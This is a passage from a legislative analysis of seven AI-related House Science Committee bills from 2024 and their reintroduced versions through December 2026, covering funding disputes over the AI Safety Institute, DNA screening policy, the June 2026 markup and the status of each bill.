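The U.S. Congress record for the NSF AI Education Act lists eleven Democratic sponsors and two Republicans, although Fong, a Republican, led the bill. This suggests that Democrats were keener on it, which a voice vote could not have shown. It does not prove that other Republicans disliked the bill, because Fong introduced it during the summer recess and many members vote for bills they never sponsor.

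### The dispute over the AI Safety Institute

The only open disagreement was about H.R. 9497, and everyone who disagreed supported the bill. Lofgren, one of its cosponsors, told the committee that the bill "significantly underfunds the activities" it would give NIST, an agency already short of resources. She also objected to the new name, the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, but promised to vote for the bill.

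FedScoop reported that Stevens then offered an amendment to remove the bill's $10 million funding level so that Congress could provide more. Stevens said that Britain had put more than $100 million into its institute, that Canada had pledged $50 million, and that Australia, Singapore and South Korea were preparing investments of their own. She argued that other countries might write the international standards for AI if the United States spent too little. Lofgren added that Britain was spending ten times what the bill would authorize.

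Stevens withdrew the amendment before a vote, saying this followed "very thoughtful discussions" with Lucas and Lofgren. The withdrawal was therefore probably part of the consensus Lofgren had described at the start. It let Stevens complain in public without putting the bill at risk or forcing Republicans to vote against more money.

Neither Stevens nor Lofgren said how many years the British and Canadian money would cover, so the figures may not be directly comparable with a single year's budget. The gap with Britain is so large, though, that a difference in the years covered is unlikely to explain all of it.

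Lucas replied that $10 million a year was "more than enough" for the present. Congress had given the institute the same amount for fiscal year 2024, and Lucas said it was double the $5 million that NIST had spent that year on all its AI work. He said removing the figure would be "handing over a blank check", but he was willing to discuss the amount later.

Parts of this defense are hard to reconcile. If Congress had given the institute $10 million for 2024, NIST's spending on all its AI work that year could have been as low as $5 million only if much of the institute's money was still unspent. Lucas did not explain the difference. FedScoop also reported that the institute had secured another $10 million in July from a government fund for modernizing technology. That was a one-time payment rather than a lasting budget, but the bill offered only half of what the institute had recently obtained.

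The bill also authorized less money than Lucas suggested. As introduced, it authorized $10 million for fiscal year 2025 and named no sum for later years, although the center would have lasted for six years. CBO's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) also puts the total authorization at $10 million. Appropriators could still have funded the center after 2025.

Lucas had a fair point that an authorizing committee should have a view on how large a new body should be. But the phrase "blank check" was too strong, because Congress would still have had to appropriate every dollar. Most of the other bills that morning named no sum, and nobody called them blank checks. The committee also wasn't opposed to large sums in general. A few minutes earlier, it had approved the NAIRR substitute, which authorized $430 million a year, 43 times as much as the institute bill.

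Stevens's amendment to remove the $10 million figure would not have given the institute any more money, and a larger number would have been a clearer request to the appropriators. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee was still debating funding in June 2026, this time over whether $20 million a year was enough.

Lofgren conceded that the name change might look cosmetic, since the institute's mission would stay the same, but feared it would "create new confusion domestically and internationally". Other countries were setting up bodies called AI safety institutes, and the American one was already working with companies under that name. The bill still listed safety among the center's purposes, along with reliability, robustness, resilience and security. No Republican explained the new name at the session. Ted Cruz had attacked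 the institute by name in the Senate six weeks earlier, so the sponsors may have wanted a name that provoked fewer conservatives.

The two chambers also had to reconcile the House bill with a Senate bill on the institute. A spokesperson for the committee's Republicans told FedScoop that the House version was more "stripped down". It left out the Senate's test facilities, prize competition and provisions on international collaboration, which the spokesperson regarded as part of NIST's ordinary work. Democratic staff thought the main difference was how the two bills treated safety and misuse, but believed the chambers could settle it in negotiations. In the committee's release that day, Lofgren acknowledged that not every bill was perfect and promised to keep working on them.

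### Voluntary guidance and later regulation

Fong said the NSF AI Education Act would expand AI education "without authorizing any new funds", and in the same speech told students in the district that they could have their tuition and living costs paid. Both statements could be true only if NSF used its existing budget, which would have meant offering few scholarships or spending less on something else.

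Jim Baird gave similar assurances about the AI Development Practices Act. He said it would provide no new money and give NIST no "regulatory powers whatsoever", and its guidelines would have "no force of law behind them". He presented voluntary standards as a way to keep American industry competitive in a race with the Chinese Communist Party. Jay Obernolte also stressed that the standards from the AI Safety Institute bill would be voluntary and based on consensus.

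Lofgren supported the same bills but saw them as possible groundwork for regulation. Lofgren said that the AI Development Practices Act was not a regulatory measure "at this point", but that the country might eventually need some regulation and NIST's work should inform it. Earlier, on the Workforce for AI Trust Act, Lofgren had said that the country would need trained experts even more once it had developed "the standards and regulations needed to govern AI systems". The guidance could therefore attract votes from Republicans who hoped it would make regulation unnecessary as well as Democrats who saw it as preparation for a later law.

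Conservative critics of NIST feared that its guidance would become rules in this way. Lofgren described the process openly, and no Republican on the committee objected. But she was in no hurry to regulate, and called it "unfortunate" that some state legislators were "rushing ahead" without the careful approach that the bill would provide.

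## What became of the bills, from late 2024 to December 2026

None of the seven bills became law in the Congress in which they were introduced. The U.S. Congress record for the NSF AI Education Act ends on 11 September 2024, the day the committee approved it, and shows no vote in the full House. The record for the LIFT AI Act ends on the same day, and the small-business bill also got no further than the committee.

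The bills had only sixteen weeks between the markup and the end of the Congress on 3 January 2025, and House members spent part of that time campaigning. The committee added to the bills awaiting action by holding a second AI markup on 25 September. The Congressional Budget Office did not publish its estimate for the DNA screening bill until December.

The seven bills did not become law through the year-end bill that Mintz had thought might carry AI provisions, so they had to start again in the next Congress, with new numbers and another committee vote. Republicans kept their House majority, Brian Babin of Texas succeeded Lucas as chair, and Lofgren remained the ranking member.

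### The two bills that passed the House

The small-business bill was reintroduced as H.R. 3679, and the House passed it on 23 February 2026. The House passed the DNA screening bill, reintroduced as H.R. 3029, in July. Caraveo, its lead sponsor in 2024, lost her seat in that year's election, so Andrea Salinas took over, and Rich McCormick was again the Republican partner.

Salinas introduced the bill on 28 April 2025, and the committee ordered it reported by voice vote the next day, according to the legislative tracker Open States. The committee could move that quickly because it had approved much the same text seven months earlier. It published its written report, H. Rept. 119-751, on 16 July 2026, and the House took up the bill four days later, almost fifteen months after the committee's vote.

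The text that the House passed, printed in the U.S. Congress record of the debate, keeps the 2024 bill's tasks for NIST, consortium, report to Congress and funding of $5 million a year. The main change is in the dates, with the funding covering fiscal years 2027 to 2031 instead of 2025 to 2029. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

Only Babin and Salinas spoke in the debate, both in favor. Babin said that responsible companies already screened their orders, and that the risk came from a lack of common technical standards. He told members that the bill "does not create a new regulatory regime". Salinas talked more about jobs and consumer confidence, and mentioned that Twist Bioscience operates in her Oregon district. She also raised the use of AI to design sequences, as Caraveo had in 2024.

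The House passed the bill under suspension of the rules, again by voice vote. BillTrack50 shows that it went to the Senate on 21 July and lists no later step.

H.R. 3029 and H.R. 3679 still need to pass the Senate. Senators usually pass minor bills by unanimous consent, which saves days of floor time but lets a single senator block a bill. That route was already difficult for AI legislation in September, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those bills would have imposed binding safeguards, which the two House bills would not, so the same senators might not object to NIST guidance.

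### Screening policy moves ahead of the bill

The DNA screening bill barely changed in two years, but federal policy on screening did. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the Biden administration's framework, which required grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen. The order also required agencies that fund life-science research to ensure that purchases were made through companies that followed the new version.

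In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan called for all institutions with federal research funding to use companies that screen both sequences and customers. It also called for the government to enforce this rather than rely on the companies' assurances.

Both administrations had therefore accepted the idea of a grant condition. But the 2025 order showed that a new administration could reopen the rule, as Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned. H.R. 3029, like its predecessor, would not put the condition into law, though the work it calls for on checking companies' screening could help enforce one.

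Unlike the common standards that Babin described to the House, the Senate bill of January 2026 and the mandatory screening that the heads of major AI companies called for would apply to companies that don't screen at all.

H.R. 3029 would also be slow to produce results. If it became law in December 2026 and the consortium met the following month, NIST's report to Congress would not be due until July 2028. An administration that wanted to enforce a grant condition before then would have to define adequate screening without the report.

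### The markup of 25 June 2026

The committee returned to the other bills on 25 June 2026, when it approved ten AI bills in one session. Three were new versions of the NSF AI Education Act, the LIFT AI Act and the Workforce for AI Trust Act, and a fourth closely resembled the AI Development Practices Act. Two more would put the NAIRR and the former AI Safety Institute into law. The remaining four dealt with federal data for training AI, labels for AI-generated content, reports of flaws in AI systems, and data centers' use of energy and water.

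This time the committee recorded its final votes. House Science Committee Republicans give the results as 33 to 0 for the NSF AI Education Act, 34 to 1 for the LIFT AI Act, and 35 to 0 for both the Workforce for AI Trust Act and the documentation bill. Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, cast the one vote against the LIFT AI Act and did not explain it at the session, according to Roll Call. Google, SeedAI and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act* (2026).

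The Workforce for AI Trust Act kept its fellowships and its work on describing AI jobs, and gained two amendments by voice vote. Emilia Sykes's amendment added research on how AI affects jobs, local economies and consumer costs, according to her office's *Rep. Sykes Secures Adoption of Workforce Amendment* (2026). The 2024 bill covered training people to manage AI's risks, and her amendment extended it to people whose work AI might change. Valerie Foushee's amendment supported independent testing of AI systems.

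The documentation bill, H.R. 6461, is now called the Resources for Evaluating and Documenting AI Models Act, or READ AI Models Act. Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, offered the substitute text that the committee adopted. Like the 2024 bill, it directs NIST to write voluntary resources for documenting AI systems. NIST would do this through a pilot program, and the resources would include standardized templates.

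The templates bring the bill closer to the nutrition label that Lucas used as a comparison in 2024, when the earlier bill had no common format. The committee's summary does not mention the 2024 bill's methods for setting "reasonable risk tolerances". The two bills share an agency and a purpose, but that does not prove one was drafted from the other. The committee also adopted an amendment by Daniel Webster, a Florida Republican, that bars "foreign countries of concern" from the pilot.

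### The two amendments that failed

In June 2026 the committee voted down two amendments, both offered by Democrats to the NSF AI Education Act, after voting down none in September 2024. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists 22 amendments besides the full substitutes. Eleven passed by voice vote, members withdrew nine, and two failed on recorded votes. Neither party's list gives the count for those two votes.

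Salinas, the bill's Democratic co-leader, offered one of them, an amendment to restore the community college Centers of AI Excellence. The 2024 bill had required the centers, and the requirement was still in the version that Vince Fong introduced in September 2025, as LegiList's *NSF AI Education Act of 2025* shows. Fong dropped it from the substitute that he brought to the markup. Salinas's amendment was softer than the original requirement, since it "allows for" the centers, according to the committee's summary, but it still failed.

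The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5351* (2026) also replaced the 2024 bill's research program for low-income, rural and Tribal students with one for K-12 students in general. The outreach campaign no longer gives priority to any kind of institution, so the seven words Summer Lee added for HBCUs and minority-serving institutions are gone. The substitute omits Suzanne Bonamici's student competitions and hackathons.

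The remaining provisions are mostly optional. NSF "may" fund scholarships, fellowships, research on teaching and a pilot network for educators, but it would have to send Congress a report on the scholarships and fellowships within seven years.

Unlike the 2024 bill, which named no sum, the substitute authorizes $1,055,060,000 a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2031, or nearly $5.3 billion in all. It adds these years to a list of authorizations in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 that covers NSF's AI research as well as education. The annual amount is the same as the 2020 law set for 2025, so this isn't a huge increase for AI education. The last of the five years would end about two years before the report was due.

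Rep. Valerie Foushee offered the other failed amendment, which would have written NSF's ExpandAI program into law. That was also the main idea of the Expanding AI Voices Act, which returned in January 2026 but was not among the ten bills in June. The amendment would have gotten the idea through the committee without a separate vote on the bill. *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026), from Foushee's office, lists the amendment as "not adopted" and gives no reason. In 2024 the committee's Republican chairman had co-led the same proposal, and nobody had spoken against it.

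Democrats complained about how the majority had run the session. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Zoe Lofgren welcomed the bills but said the process had "strayed from the usual good faith efforts". She said Republicans had struck down some Democratic priorities and kept others from being considered, such as "the inclusion of community colleges in our AI future". That example is fair as a description of the centers but too broad for the bill as a whole, since community college students can still receive its scholarships.

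Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, made the complaint about blocked amendments. Her amendment would have had NIST study how data centers' energy and water use affects nearby communities. Roll Call reported that she told the committee the majority had threatened to pull the whole data center bill if she offered the amendment, and she did not offer it. Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members should not assume the committee would adopt an idea because somebody had offered it. His reply did not address her complaint that the amendment never got a vote.

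It is unclear why Republicans rejected the centers and ExpandAI. A dislike of new duties for NSF would explain why the substitute dropped the centers, but not the vote against an amendment that allowed the centers without requiring them. Not every Republican objected to the ideas themselves. Three weeks before the markup, Republican Jay Obernolte had released a draft of a much larger AI bill, written with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* has one section on community college centers of AI excellence and another on expanding capacity in AI science. Some Republicans may have preferred to settle these questions in the larger bill, or to hold the provisions back to trade for Democratic votes.

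### A larger bill and a shorter calendar

The Great American AI Act offered several of the 2024 proposals another route to the House floor. Its sections also cover AI lessons in schools, scholarships and the documentation of AI models. But the draft would override many state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Including scholarships may win the bill some votes, but the scholarships could then fail because of a fight over state laws.

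By July, a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, had taken up the draft's proposals for audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced AI (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

None of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lack of floor time only partly explains this, since the House had passed a bill on data centers' energy costs the day before. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Instead, the House left early and was not due back until after the November elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*).

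That left only the weeks between the elections and 3 January 2027, when the 119th Congress ends. So late in a Congress, members usually attach smaller measures to the annual defense authorization bill. The House had passed its version by mid-October and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The National AI Initiative Act, which the NSF AI Education Act would amend, is a good precedent because it became law as part of a defense bill.

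Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They will choose the committee chairs from January, so members who lost the votes on community colleges and ExpandAI can expect a more receptive committee if those bills have to be introduced a third time. Democrats' early promises, though, were mostly to investigate technology companies.

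### Status of the seven bills

| Bill in 2024 | Version in the 119th Congress | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 9194) | H.R. 3029, same name | Passed the House 20 July 2026; sent to the Senate |
| Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act (H.R. 9197) | H.R. 3679, same name | Passed the House 23 February 2026 |
| LIFT AI Act (H.R. 9211) | H.R. 5584, same name | Approved by committee 34–1, 25 June 2026 |
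| Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9215) | H.R. 9334, same name | Approved by committee 35–0, 25 June 2026 |
| NSF AI Education Act (H.R. 9402) | H.R. 5351, same name | Approved by committee 33–0, 25 June 2026, without the community college centers |
| Expanding AI Voices Act (H.R. 9403) | Same name | Reintroduced January 2026; amendment to codify ExpandAI failed 25 June 2026 |
| AI Development Practices Act (H.R. 9466) | Similar bill: READ AI Models Act (H.R. 6461) | Approved by committee 35–0, 25 June 2026 |
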